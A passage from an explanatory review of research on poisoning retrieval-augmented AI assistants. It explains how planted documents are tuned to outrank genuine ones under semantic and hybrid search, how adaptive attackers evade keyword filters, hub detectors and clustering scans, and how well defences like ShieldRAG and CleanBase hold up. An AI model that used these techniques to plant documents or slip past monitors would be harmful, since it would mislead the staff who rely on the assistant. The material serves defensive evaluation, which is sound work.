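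Nouyep and colleagues assume the attacker is an employee with legitimate access under one policy who colludes with the cloud provider to get pairs from another. To use a forged query, the employee must also send it straight to the database, bypassing the trusted server. Neither the collusion nor this direct access is part of normal operation, and the *Trans-RAG* paper leaves collusion between organisations to future work. Still, a few hundred pairs is not many if the target policy covers texts that outsiders already know, such as press releases, because anyone can compute their original embeddings. Nouyep and colleagues recovered embeddings but did not turn them back into text, which the added noise in some designs might make harder.

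Chakraborttii and colleagues rotated their deleted embeddings with a secret matrix, which cut ROUGE-L from 0.207 to 0.073, about the level of guessing. Using the matrix to reverse the rotation brought the score back to 0.215, and an intruder who got into the trusted server could do the same after finding the matrix in its configuration.

Even without any pairs or secrets, the provider can group the embeddings by policy. Nouyep and colleagues ran a standard clustering program on the transformed embeddings, and it sorted them by policy almost perfectly in every test. A provider could see that a new group of documents had appeared and was growing quickly, which might hint at an upcoming merger. An ordinary metadata filter can reveal the same thing, since the database stores a label with each chunk.

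To block forged queries, Nouyep and colleagues suggest that the trusted server authenticate each transformed query before the database accepts it. They also suggest changing the secrets periodically, so that an attacker can collect fewer pairs under each one, but they have tested neither measure. A company that runs its own database can get the same separation between users more simply with a metadata filter. The transformations are more useful when an outside provider holds the embeddings, and then mainly if the provider can't match them to known texts. They hide embeddings from a reader, but signatures are needed to detect whether someone has replaced one.

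## Does adding keyword search keep poisoned documents out?

Adding keyword search to semantic search works well against attackers who tune their text only for embeddings, but poorly if they also use the question's words. A contributor can poison an assistant's answers without breaking into the vector store, provided the planted document ranks near the top for the target question. The attacker can use software to adjust the document's wording until its embedding is close to the question's. The resulting text may share few words with the question, so a keyword search would rank it low. Many companies already run both kinds of search because keyword search is better at finding surnames and product codes, so they may have this defence without knowing it.

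### How BM25 scores a chunk

Most keyword searches use a score called BM25. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026), a study that used it to look up reference passages for exam questions, gives a common version of the formula. For a question Q and a chunk D,

BM25(Q, D) = sum over the words t in Q of IDF(t) × (k₁ + 1) f(t, D) / (f(t, D) + K(D))

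K(D) = k₁ (1 − b + b |D| / d̄)

IDF(t) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

- **f(t, D)** is the number of times the word t occurs in the chunk.
- **|D|** is the chunk's length in words, and **d̄** is the average length of all chunks.
- **N** is the number of chunks in the store, and **n** is the number that contain t.
- **k₁** and **b** are settings, often about 1.2 and 0.75. They control how much repetition and length matter.

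Inverse document frequency (IDF) gives rare words more weight. If "parental" occurs in 20 of a store's 10,000 chunks, "leave" in 500 and "the" in 9,900, their weights are 6.19, 2.99 and 0.01. For the question "How much parental leave do I get?", a chunk of average length that contains "parental" and "leave" once each scores 9.18. A chunk containing "sixteen weeks' absence after a birth or adoption" answers the question but scores 0, because BM25 doesn't match synonyms.

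Repeating a word helps less each time. In a chunk of average length, two occurrences count 1.4 times as much as one, ten count about twice as much, and no number of occurrences counts more than 2.2 times as much. Words count more in shorter chunks. A single occurrence in a chunk of half the average length counts 1.26 times as much as in an average one. A planted text can therefore score well without conspicuous repetition, because a short paragraph that uses each of the question's rarer words once gets a large part of the available score.

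### Two ways to merge the rankings

A hybrid system has to combine the BM25 scores with the dense scores, which measure how close the embeddings are. One method is a weighted sum. BM25 has no upper limit, so the system first puts both sets of scores on the same scale. It usually subtracts the lowest score for that question and divides by the gap between the lowest and the highest, which gives the best chunk 1 and the worst 0. Then

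score = α × dense + (1 − α) × BM25

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. At α = 1 the search is purely semantic. Suppose a poisoned text has a dense score of 1.0 and a keyword score of 0.1, while a genuine chunk has 0.8 and 0.9. At α = 0.5 the poisoned text gets 0.55 and the genuine one 0.85, so the genuine one ranks higher. The poisoned text would win only if α were above 0.8.

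The other common method, reciprocal rank fusion, ignores the scores and uses only each chunk's position in the two lists:

score = 1 / (60 + dense rank) + 1 / (60 + keyword rank)

With the conventional constant of 60, a poisoned text that is first in the dense list and fortieth in the keyword list scores 1/61 + 1/100 = 0.026. A genuine chunk that is third in the dense list and second in the keyword list scores 1/63 + 1/62 = 0.032, so it ranks higher.

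A text that is missing from the keyword list scores only 1/61, or 0.016, which is less than the 0.018 for a chunk ranked fiftieth in both lists. But the poisoned text drops out of the top five only if at least five other chunks rank reasonably well in both lists, and there may not be that many on a subject that few documents cover.

### Fifty attacks on a security forum

The most favourable result for hybrid search comes from Thornton's *Semantic Chameleon* (2026). The document store held 67,941 questions and answers from Security Stack Exchange, a computer security forum. Each of 50 attacks planted two documents. One was mostly legitimate advice, intended to blend in, and the other contained harmful instructions, such as how to switch off a login check. A program replaced words in both, step by step, to improve their position in the embedding space while keeping the text readable. The attacker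 needed to know roughly what users would ask and to have the system's embedding model or a similar one.

Thornton counted a co-retrieval when both of an attack's documents reached the top five for the target question. An attack was stealthy if its documents came up for fewer than 30% of a set of harmless questions, and it succeeded overall if it was stealthy and achieved co-retrieval. With semantic search alone, 19 of the 50 attacks (38%) achieved co-retrieval. With hybrid search, none did, whether α was 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3.

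Adding keyword search helped because the program could measure how each small change moved the embedding but had no comparable guide to the keyword score, which rises only when a word matches exactly. Even with 70% of the weight on the dense score, the forum's genuine posts ranked higher because of their keyword scores. Zero successful attacks in 50 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%, so the improvement over 38% is too large to be chance.

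However, co-retrieval counts an attack as successful only if both documents are retrieved, which makes the defence look stronger than a less strict test would. With semantic search, at least one of the two documents reached the top five in 36 of the 50 attacks. Thornton doesn't give this figure for hybrid search, so the 0% shows that hybrid search kept the two documents from being retrieved together, but not how often it retrieved the one containing all the harmful instructions. That document might do damage by itself. Language models given only the harmless-looking document produced no harmful output, but Thornton didn't test them with only the harmful one.

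### When the attacker targets both searches

Thornton then changed the program to also reward words shared with the target question. Both planted documents now reached the model in all 25 trials at each of the three values of α. The overall success rate was below 100% only because some trials failed the stealth requirement.

| Attack tuned for | Search | Documents in the store | Both retrieved | Both retrieved and stealthy |
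|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Semantic | 67,941 | 38% | 6% |
| Embeddings | Hybrid, any α tested | 67,941 | 0% | 0% |
| Embeddings and keywords | Hybrid, α = 0.7 | 2,000 | 100% | 20% |
| Embeddings and keywords | Hybrid, α = 0.5 | 2,000 | 100% | 36% |
| Embeddings and keywords | Hybrid, α = 0.3 | 2,000 | 100% | 44% |

The improved attack did better against hybrid search than the original attack did against semantic search. Co-retrieval rose from 38% to 100%, and overall success rose from 6% to between 20% and 44%. Thornton concludes that hybrid search still makes attacks considerably harder, but this compares the 38% co-retrieval rate for semantic search with the 20% to 44% overall success rates for hybrid search.

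Hybrid search didn't necessarily make things worse, because the stores were different. Thornton tested the improved attack on a sample of 2,000 forum documents, 34 times smaller than the full collection. A planted text outranked by 100 documents in the full store would be outranked by only about three in a random sample of that size, so it would reach the top five. Thornton didn't test the improved attack against semantic search alone, so these results don't show how much of its success hybrid search prevented, if any. The records of the original attack are also inconsistent. One table lists 31 of the 50 attacks as stealthy under semantic search and another lists 24, although both report three overall successes.

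Whether hybrid search stops an attack also depends on the other documents in the store. In another experiment, Thornton ran 25 attacks tuned only for embeddings on a sample of 2,000 Wikipedia articles from FEVER, a fact-checking collection. Hybrid search had stopped every such attack on the forum, but here it retrieved both planted documents in all 25 trials, as semantic search did. Wikipedia articles rarely discuss how to get past a login system, so the planted documents had little competition. They also came up for at least 92% of the harmless questions.

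Thornton scores these attacks as failures because they weren't stealthy, and describes the collection as the defence. That is true only if somebody is watching for documents that come up too often. Otherwise, a poisoned document that appears for nearly every question does more harm than one that appears for a single question. A company handbook with two pages on parental leave may resemble the Wikipedia sample more than the forum, where thousands of posts compete on each subject.

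The results also don't support Thornton's advice to set α at 0.5 or lower. Every value stopped the original attack on the forum, and the improved attack did worst at 0.7, where keywords counted least, though with 25 trials at each setting, the gap between 5 successes and 11 could be chance. The gap also concerns only stealth, since the search retrieved the planted documents for the target question every time. Adding keywords to the attack documents without the combined tuning failed in all 25 configurations that Thornton tried.

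A smaller test used 156,777 documents from a company that sells network security products. Three attacks tuned for other collections failed, while three tuned with the company's own embedding model ranked first or second. Thornton takes this as evidence that attacks don't transfer between collections. But the failed attacks had also been tuned for a different embedding model, so either difference could explain why they failed.

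Thornton tested what happens when planted documents get through by giving five language models both planted documents and five harmless ones, in 15 scenarios each. An automatic comparison of wording found the harmful instructions in 7 of GPT-5.3's answers, 8 each for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, 9 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14 for Llama 4. When GPT-4o-mini judged the same answers for safety, it found a violation in only 1 of Claude's, compared with 5 of GPT-5.3's and 14 of Llama 4's. Claude therefore did second worst on the first measure but best on the second. The wording comparison probably counted answers that mentioned the planted advice without recommending it. Every model failed at least once on both measures, so keeping the documents out is still worthwhile.

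### Planted text in the question's own words

An attacker can match keywords without an optimisation program. Suppose the handbook grants "sixteen weeks' absence after a birth or adoption", and somebody adds a wiki page that says "Parental leave is now two weeks". An employee asks, "How much parental leave do I get?" The handbook's chunk might have a dense score of 0.95 and the wiki page 0.90, so semantic search alone would rank the handbook first. But the handbook's chunk contains none of the question's main words and gets a keyword score of 0, while the wiki page gets 1. At α = 0.5 the totals are 0.475 for the handbook and 0.95 for the wiki page, so adding keyword search moves the false page to the top.

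*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) found that embedding models, like keyword search, favour literal word matches. When the researchers wrote poisoned documents that exploited this and similar preferences, the models ranked them above the document with the real evidence every time. Copying the question's words can therefore raise a text's rank in both searches, which makes keyword search a weaker second check than it first appears.

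Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, using 623 questions from two public collections, SciFact (scientific abstracts) and NFCorpus (nutrition and medicine). For each question, they added five documents that contained the full question followed by an unrelated instruction. Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026) used 300 SciFact questions in *SearchInject*, with a more varied set of four page types that included near-copies of genuine abstracts and pages with the question's words in their titles. Three researchers worked on both studies. The table shows how often a planted document reached the top ten results.

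| Test | Keyword (BM25) | Semantic (LSA) | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact, full question copied | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| NFCorpus, full question copied | 87.6% | 82.4% | 91.0% |
| SciFact, four kinds of page | 94.1% | 84.5% | 91.6% |

Hybrid search did no better than semantic search alone in any of these tests, and in two it did worse. On NFCorpus, where Sung and colleagues used reciprocal rank fusion, it let in more planted documents than either keyword or semantic search alone. Reciprocal rank fusion promotes texts that rank fairly well in both lists, as a text that copies the question usually does. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, near-copies of genuine abstracts were the hardest kind of page to get into the results, but hybrid search still admitted 68% of them, compared with 59% for semantic search.

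For the semantic part, both studies used latent semantic analysis (LSA), an older method that infers similarity from which words tend to occur in the same documents. Sung and colleagues also tried a modern neural embedding model, BGE-small, but didn't combine it with BM25. On its own, BGE-small retrieved planted documents for 100% of the questions on SciFact and 98.8% on NFCorpus. Almost every attack already succeeded, so adding keyword search could hardly have made the result worse, and a text that contains the whole question would score well on keywords too.

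The attacker doesn't have to know the exact question. Sung and colleagues looked separately at 162 SciFact questions with at least eight significant words. Planted documents containing two of a question's significant words, chosen at random, reached the top ten hybrid search results for 39.5% of the questions. With four words, they did so for 89.5%. Employees often type short questions with only two or three significant words, and an attacker could easily guess words like "parental leave".

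A fluent poisoned document can be retrieved even if the attacker hasn't seen any of the users' questions. In *MIRAGE*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) used a language model to generate questions that various kinds of user might ask, then worked them into a single readable document. The attack was more effective than earlier ones across three retrievers and three language models, even though the attacker couldn't see inside the system. A document built around likely questions will probably share many of their words, so adding keyword search may do little to lower its rank. *The RAG Paradox* (2025) gives another reason such text can rank well in both embedding and keyword search. Embedding models tend to score text written by language models higher, and a false version that keeps the original's terms stays easy to find by keyword.

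Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, tested keyword search (BM25) and dense search separately. They altered product descriptions to make a shopping assistant recommend the product, then checked whether products that had ranked tenth were still in the top ten. Averaged over seven attacks, 77.0% stayed in the top ten under BM25 and 82.8% under dense search. One attack, which appended a fixed command to the description, accounted for nearly half of this gap. For the three attacks written by a language model, the averages were 90.0% under BM25 and 93.5% under dense search. BM25 was a slightly better filter, but neither method kept out much of the fluent text the language model wrote.

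Some evidence favors hybrid search. *SafeRAG* (Liang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested attack texts, most of them written by hand, on 100 questions about Chinese news. Hybrid search resisted an attack that floods the store with passages containing only part of the answer better than BM25 or dense search alone, and adding a reranker helped further. Dense search alone was also the most vulnerable to a fake safety warning that quotes the question and tells the model to refuse. However, hybrid search with a reranker was the most vulnerable to genuine passages with a fact changed. An altered passage keeps nearly all of the original's words, so neither keyword nor dense search is likely to rank it much lower.

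### Rejecting texts that match too well

Some planted documents copy the question they target, so a system could reject chunks that share too many words with the question. Sung and colleagues tested such a filter on their hybrid search. It calculates the share of the question's words that a chunk contains, giving rare words more weight, and rejects chunks above a set limit. A limit of 95% removed every planted document that copied a full question, but it also removed genuine documents. Without any attack, the filter lowered nDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards relevant documents near the top, from 0.465 to 0.440 on SciFact and from 0.267 to 0.134 on NFCorpus. Questions in NFCorpus average about 2.5 significant words, so a good answer often contains them all.

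Poisoned documents that used only four of the question's words were harder to filter out. With the 95% limit, they still got through for 78% of SciFact questions. Lowering the limit to 40% reduced that to 5.3%, but search quality without an attack fell sharply to 0.082.

*ShieldRAG* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) retrieves five passages by dense search, gives each a BM25 score and keeps those that score between −1.5 and 2.0. The upper limit should catch text stuffed with the question's words, and the lower limit should catch text with too few of them. The scores are small because ShieldRAG measures how rare a word is among the five retrieved passages instead of in the whole store.

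The lower limit can't work as Wei and colleagues describe. A passage with none of the question's words scores exactly 0, which is inside the permitted range, and a score below −1.5 is possible only if some words have negative weights. An older version of IDF, ln((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)), gives negative weights to words that appear in more than half of the passages. With five passages, a word that appears in all of them has a weight of −2.4. If ShieldRAG uses this version, the lower limit removes passages for sharing words with the rest. That would catch a batch of similar poisoned texts, but also five genuine passages on the same subject. The upper limit can also reject relevant passages. If two of the question's words appear in only one of the five passages, and that passage is of average length, it scores about 2.2 and ShieldRAG rejects it, even if it is the only relevant one.

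After filtering the passages, ShieldRAG prompts the language model for a separate answer from each one that remains. It turns each answer into a new question, searches again without the passages it has already used, and filters the new results in the same way. The model then extracts the claims that seem well supported and combines them with information from its training.

Wei and colleagues tested the full ShieldRAG system with Llama 3.1 8B on 100 questions from Natural Questions, with five poisoned documents per question, generated with a mixture of three attack methods. An ordinary RAG system gave the attacker's answer to 64% of the questions, while ShieldRAG did so for 5%. They then removed parts of the system to see what each contributed.

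| Version of ShieldRAG | Attacker's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 5% | 77% |
| Upper limit only | 11% | 71% |
| Lower limit only | 12% | 70% |
| No keyword filter | 12% | 70% |
| Passages from the first search allowed again | 19% | 64% |
| One answer and one new question instead of several | 22% | 60% |

Either limit alone had almost no effect here, and both together changed the outcome for about seven questions in 100. The second search with fresh passages contributed more. Much of the remaining protection comes from what the model learned in training, since Llama answered 81% of these questions correctly without any documents. Its training data covers where the San Jose Sharks play, one of the paper's examples, but not a private company's rules on parental leave.

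Wei and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker. They gave GPT-4o the two limits and each poisoned document's current score, and it had up to ten attempts per question to rewrite the documents so that their scores fell within the permitted range. On 100 questions from another dataset, HotpotQA, the average number of poisoned documents that passed the keyword filter rose from 1.07 to 2.27 out of five. The share of questions with the attacker's answer rose from 20% to 27%, and correct answers fell from 56% to 51%. The rewriting thus made the keyword filter much less effective, but the later steps still limited the damage. A real attacker would find the rewriting harder, because each score depends on the other passages retrieved and an outsider can't normally see it. However, the researchers didn't test attackers who adapt to the system's final answers, which any user can see.

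ShieldRAG calls the language model an average of nine times per question. In the tests, it took about two seconds per question, nearly five times as long as the 0.4 seconds for ordinary RAG.

### The effect on ordinary searches

Hybrid search is much cheaper, and many companies use it because they expect better results. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) cites research by Lumer and Subbiah in which hybrid search consistently beat both keyword and dense search when AI agents looked for tools and information. *A Study on the Efficiency and Generalization of Light Hybrid Retrievers* (2022) also found that hybrid search lost less quality than dense search when questions contained typos, missing words or synonyms.

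The improvement depends on both parts being good. Without any attack, Sung and colleagues measured these nDCG scores:

| Collection | BM25 | LSA | Hybrid of the two | BGE-small alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 0.662 | 0.295 | 0.465 | 0.713 |
| NFCorpus | 0.308 | 0.221 | 0.267 | 0.345 |

The hybrid did worse than BM25 alone on both collections because its semantic search was weak. A hybrid could likewise do worse than a strong embedding model alone if its keyword search suits the documents badly, as an English index would for files in several languages.

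Thornton didn't measure search quality at any value of α, so the advice to use 0.5 or less isn't based on evidence about search quality. A developer can measure it with little effort by collecting a hundred real questions, marking the chunk that answers each one, and counting how often that chunk reaches the top five at several values of α. By adding a few false chunks that reuse the questions' wording, the developer can also count how often those reach the top five in the same run.

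## Can planted items be found by scanning the index?

Scanning an index works well for finding documents that come up for many unrelated questions and embeddings that someone has altered substantially, but poorly for finding a document aimed at one question, such as the false wiki page on parental leave that hybrid search moved to the top. A monitor can measure where a chunk's embedding lies, how often searches return the chunk, and for which questions. These measurements don't depend on whether the text is true, so a monitor can compute them for a million chunks with little compute, but it can't distinguish a false chunk from a true one that answers the same question.

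### Embeddings in unusual places

The simplest signal is distance from the centre of the collection. The monitor averages all the embeddings to get a centroid c, then scores each embedding x:

distance(x) = 1 − cos(x, c)

In a store of personnel documents, a planted page about breaking into servers would probably score high, but one that gives the wrong length of parental leave would not, because it covers the same subject as the genuine page. The score can also raise false alarms in a mixed store, where the only manual for the office boiler may lie further from the centre than any planted text.

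Density models are more flexible because they learn which regions the embeddings usually occupy. An Isolation Forest repeatedly splits the data at random values and counts the splits needed to separate each embedding from the rest. Outliers take few splits. A One-Class SVM (support vector machine) draws a boundary around most of its training data and flags anything outside it. Both methods need a set of embeddings that the company believes are clean.

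In *VectorSmuggle*, Wanger (2026) tested both models on embeddings that an insider had altered after the embedding model produced them. Wanger reports the results as AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random altered embedding as more suspicious than a random clean one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Cosine similarity to the original | Isolation Forest AUC | One-Class SVM AUC | Caught by Isolation Forest at a 1% false positive rate |
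|---|---|---|---|
| 0.336 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 100% |
| 0.527 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 100% |
| 0.874 | 0.864 | 1.000 | 39% |
| 0.964 | 0.638 | 0.796 | 10% |
| 1.000 (one class of small change) | 0.498 | 0.501 | 0% |

Whenever an alteration cut the similarity below 0.95, at least one detector had an AUC of 0.85 or higher. But the Isolation Forest, with an AUC of 0.864, still missed 61% of the altered embeddings at a 1% false positive rate. The test used only 27 embeddings for training and 41 for testing.

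The result in the last row is better supported. Small changes of this kind leave the overall distribution of the embeddings almost intact, so the detectors have nothing to measure. Detection stayed at chance with four other embedding models and on a medical collection of 16,763 chunks.

Both detectors also failed against an adaptive attacker in a separate test on 128-dimensional embeddings, in which Wanger gave the attacker full access to the One-Class SVM. Both rated the altered embeddings as more normal than the clean ones, with AUCs of zero. The One-Class SVM did perfectly detect random changes within the same size limit. Because of these results, Wanger recommends statistical detection only as a first filter.

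A company that still has the source text can embed it again with the same model and compare the result with the stored embedding, which should reveal any change larger than rounding error. A signature made at ingestion can do the same without running the model again. Companies have to add such checks themselves. Wanger surveyed the documentation of seven vector stores (Qdrant, Pinecone, Weaviate, Milvus, Chroma, pgvector and FAISS) and found that none had built-in integrity checks for embeddings or anomaly detection at ingestion.

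### Chunks that come up for everything

Ordinary text gets an ordinary embedding, so density models have little to detect. Counting how many different questions retrieve each chunk can be more revealing. A hub is an item that appears in the top k for an unusually large number of different questions. Some hubs arise naturally, because in spaces with hundreds of dimensions a few points tend to be near neighbours of very many others. An attacker can also build one, and a hub that contains an instruction to the model could affect staff whatever they ask about. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) cites an image-search experiment in which one planted item ranked first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 queries.

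Habler and colleagues' detector, which Cisco released as open-source software, runs thousands of test queries and records how often each item appears in the top k results. The average rate is k divided by the number of items, so with 5,000 items and k = 20, it is 0.4% of queries. Habler and colleagues put the rate for adversarial hubs at 20% to 50% or more.

To decide which rates are abnormal, the detector uses a robust z-score. An ordinary z-score subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, but a large hub inflates both and so partly hides itself. The robust version uses the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the rates from their own median:

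z = (rate − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

The factor 1.4826 makes the result comparable with an ordinary z-score when the data follow a bell curve. Suppose seven chunks have rates of 1%, 2%, 2%, 3%, 3%, 4% and 40%. The median is 3%, and the distances from it are 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 37 percentage points, so the MAD is 1 point. The last chunk's robust z-score is 37 / 1.4826, or about 25, while its ordinary z-score is only 2.4.

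The formula needs an adjustment for large stores. If a monitor runs 10,000 queries with k = 20 on a million chunks, the results can include at most 200,000 different chunks. At least 800,000 chunks never appear, so the median and the MAD are both zero and the division fails. *When Global Gating Is Enough* (Pathak and Sharma, 2026) avoids this in its version of the formula by never dividing by less than 1/n, where n is the number of test queries.

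A high rate alone doesn't show whether a chunk is popular within one subject or comes up for everything. The Cisco detector therefore groups the test queries into C clusters by meaning and calculates p_c, the share of a chunk's appearances that come from cluster c. The normalised entropy is

spread = −(sum over clusters of p_c log p_c) / log C

A chunk's spread ranges from 0, when all its appearances come from one cluster of questions, to 1, when they come equally from every cluster. With four clusters, a handbook chunk that gets 97% of its appearances from questions about personnel and 1% from each of the other clusters has a spread of 0.12. A planted chunk that gets 25% from each cluster has a spread of 1. In tests, hubs built to appear for every kind of question had a spread of 0.92, and hubs aimed at one topic had a spread of 0.06.

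### How many reviews it takes

The detector ranks all items by a weighted combination of these and other signals, and a person reviews the top of the list. The alert budget is the share of items that the person has time to review. Habler and colleagues planted hubs in two collections of images and one of financial texts.

| Collection | Items | Planted hubs | Items reviewed | Hubs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
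| Food-101 (images) | 5,010 | 10 | 10 (0.2%) | 9 |
| Food-101 (images) | 5,010 | 10 | 20 (0.4%) | 10 |
| MS-COCO (images) | 5,008 | 10 | 10 (0.2%) | 9 |
| MS-COCO (images) | 5,008 | 10 | 20 (0.4%) | 10 |
| FiQA (financial text) | 5,005 | 5 | 5 (0.1%) | 5 |

On the images, a 0.2% budget gave 90% recall and a 0.4% budget gave 100%. These percentages are small partly because the collections are small. In a store of a million documents, 0.2% is 2,000 reviews, or about 67 hours at two minutes each. If the store contained ten planted hubs, at least 1,990 of those reviews would be false alarms.

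A fixed score cutoff could avoid most of that work. When Habler and colleagues ran the detector on a million web passages with no planted hubs, the 2,000 highest-ranked passages all scored below 10, so a cutoff of 10 would have raised no false alarms. The planted hubs in the earlier tests had scored between 13 and 17, but those tests used collections of about 5,000 items, and nobody tested whether a hub in the larger collection would score as high. A company can test this by adding a few harmless hubs to a copy of its own index.

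The attacks were also fairly easy to detect. The attacker optimised embeddings directly, without having to write text that would produce them, and knew nothing about the detector. Habler and colleagues leave adaptive attackers to future work.

### Hubs within one topic

An attacker might want a document to appear for every question about pay but for nothing else. To see whether a scan would catch such documents, Habler and colleagues planted ten hubs that each targeted one topic, alongside 15 harmless hubs that came up for everything. When they scanned the whole collection with a budget of ten alerts, all ten alerts went to harmless hubs, so the scan found none of the targeted ones. A scan that used only queries from the targeted topic found them all.

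The second scan was directed at the right topic, but a company that doesn't know which topic to check would have to scan them all. Ten alerts for each of 100 topics could mean up to 1,000 reviews.

Pathak and Sharma tested hubs on 100,000 documents with five embedding models, and checking each topic separately never beat the global check in their main comparison. They attribute this to the models crowding their embeddings into a narrow cone, so that a text close to many questions on one topic is also close to questions on others. The exception was COVID-19 research, a small, isolated topic with only 50 queries, where a hub could evade both checks.

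The two results can be reconciled. The global scan in Cisco's test separated the targeted hubs from ordinary items with an AUC of 0.995, but the targeted hubs missed the top ten because other hubs ranked higher. Pathak and Sharma used a fixed threshold instead of a fixed number of alerts, so harmless hubs couldn't displace the harmful ones. A company that uses a threshold may not need separate scans if it can handle all the resulting alerts.

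Many of those alerts will concern useful documents. Pathak and Sharma set their threshold to flag about 1% of ordinary documents, and it flagged 1.2% of a random sample. But it flagged 862 of 1,000 natural hubs, the genuine documents that came up most often for real questions. Deleting these automatically would remove some of the most heavily used documents in the store. A reviewer could approve them once and keep a list, but to tell them from planted hubs, the reviewer would need something other than the hub score, such as the document's source.

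Detection was also less reliable when the attacker had to produce actual text. The global check caught 91% of these text-based hubs on average over five runs, and 79% in the worst run. With one embedding model, E5-large, it caught only 58% of the topic hubs even when the attacker could choose embeddings freely.

### Documents aimed at one question

Hub detection isn't designed to catch the attacks researchers study most, in which a few documents change the answer to one question. A false page on parental leave needs to come up only when somebody asks about it, just as the genuine page does. Even a broader attack can stay below the threshold. *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (2026) reports that when whole topics were attacked in a Wikipedia collection of two million documents, hub detection found none of the planted ones.

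Thornton, whose tests of hybrid search used a security forum and Wikipedia, also tried a monitor that compares two kinds of query. The operator prepares a list of sensitive queries, such as how to get past a login check, and a list of ordinary ones. The query pattern differential (QPD) of a document d is

QPD(d) = sensitive rate / (sensitive rate + ordinary rate)

where each rate is how often the search returns the document for queries of that kind. A document with a sensitive rate of 9% and an ordinary rate of 1% scores 0.9. A document planted to appear only for certain sensitive queries should score close to 1.

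Thornton compared QPD with three other detectors. One measured distance from the centroid, one looked for unusual words, and one looked for pairs of documents that came up together unusually often. The table gives each detector's best F1 score.

| Detector | Wikipedia | Security forum |
|---|---|---|
| Query pattern differential | 0.632 | 0.171 |
| Unusual words | 0.400 | 0.010 |
| Distance from the centroid | 0.182 | 0.014 |
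| Pairs that come up together | 0.182 | 0.003 |

Every detector did much worse on the security forum, because the planted documents used words that are common in its genuine posts. The unusual-word detector averages the IDF (BM25's measure of rarity) of a document's words. If "bypass" occurs in 10 of 10,000 general articles, its IDF is 6.9, but if it occurs in 1,000 of 10,000 security posts, its IDF is 2.3, and a planted document that uses it looks ordinary. The centroid detector has the same problem, since a text about disabling a login check is far from the average encyclopedia article but close to the average security post.

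QPD is less affected because it measures which queries bring up a document, not which words the document contains. A genuine post about login bypasses can still look like a planted document, since it also comes up mainly for sensitive queries. In a company, the genuine salary policy would probably have a high QPD too. The choice of sensitive queries also matters, because a false page on parental leave won't stand out if the list doesn't cover parental leave.

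At a false positive rate of 0.01%, QPD detected 16.7% of the planted documents on the security forum, with 6.8 alerts a day, and 66.7% on Wikipedia, with 9.7. These alert counts are 0.01% of the 67,941 and 96,561 documents in the two collections, so they assume one scan of the whole store each day. In a store that changes slowly, the same few documents would probably trigger the alerts every day, so there would be fewer to review once someone had cleared them.

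Thornton describes the detection results as exploratory, and some of them conflict. The unusual-word detector reportedly caught 66.7% of the planted documents on the forum with 68 false alarms. Those figures imply an F1 score of at least 0.05, however few documents were planted, but the best score in the table is 0.010. The comparison between the collections is plausible, but the exact figures are weak evidence.

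### Groups of near-identical documents

Attackers often plant several versions of a false document to fill more of the top k results, and these versions tend to resemble one another. *CleanBase* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scans the whole store for such groups. It links each document to its ten nearest neighbours, then keeps only links whose similarity is more than 2.5 standard deviations above the average. It flags any group of at least three documents that are all linked to one another.

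Across six collections, CleanBase missed 5.7% of the documents from the PoisonedRAG attack when the attacker couldn't see the embedding model, and 34.2% when the attacker could. On Natural Questions, removing the flagged documents cut the attack's success rate from 88% to 12% when the attacker couldn't see the model, but only from 91% to 73% when the attacker could. The version of the attack that uses the model fits each document to the question separately, so its documents resemble one another less.

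An attacker who knew every detail of CleanBase could make the planted documents less alike, and the detector then missed 96.1% of them. This change also weakened the attack, which succeeded 38.7% of the time on average without any defence, compared with 48.8% for the original. CleanBase lowered the success rate of the adapted attack only to 37.3%, so it did little beyond forcing the attacker to adapt. Attacks that plant only one or two documents per question, such as CorruptRAG, are too small for CleanBase to detect.

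The false positive rate averaged 1.9%. On Natural Questions, which has 2.68 million documents, it was 1.8%, or about 48,000 genuine documents. Removing them did not measurably harm the search, which found a correct document for 52.2% of the test questions both before and after. Jin and colleagues attribute this to overlap between documents in these collections. Removal is riskier for a company, because CleanBase flags every member of a group. If three departments keep nearly identical copies of the leave policy, automatic removal would delete all three.

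### Checking documents on arrival

With a nightly scan, a document planted in the morning stays in use for the whole working day. A check at ingestion can close this gap. Pathak and Sharma keep a fixed set of 5,571 test queries and record how similar a document must be to each query to enter its top ten results. They quarantine any new document that would enter the top ten for about four or more of these queries. The check added about 3% to ingestion time, most of which was spent computing the embedding.

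The check examines each document separately, so a group of planted documents can pass if each one looks ordinary. In a later paper, Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, argue that no detector can solve this using only the new documents' embeddings and a fixed set of test queries. To such a detector, several planted documents about one obscure question can look the same as a genuine upload on a new specialist subject. They express the limit as

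recall ≤ false positive rate + TV

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how different planted and genuine uploads look to the detector. It is 0 if they look identical and 1 if they never overlap. If TV is 0.05, a detector that flags 1% of genuine uploads can catch at most 6% of planted ones.

Pathak and Sharma then trained a classifier on every such feature they could compute. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 4.2% of the attacks. For this test, they had moved the embeddings of groups of real documents to the kind of sparsely covered region where the attacks lay. When they left the embeddings in place, the classifier perfectly separated genuine documents, even those on niche subjects, from the attacks. The inequality holds for any data, but how much it restricts a real company's detector depends on how often genuine uploads land in such regions, which the paper doesn't measure.

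A monitor that also watched real queries caught all 300 attacks at the same false positive rate. It looked for groups of recent documents retrieved almost exclusively for one question, as the planted documents were. A genuine upload on a new subject is usually retrieved for a variety of questions. The monitor works less well if many people already ask the target question, if the documents are no longer new, or if the attacker can send queries to create artificial demand. It could also flag a genuine page on a subject that only one employee asks about.

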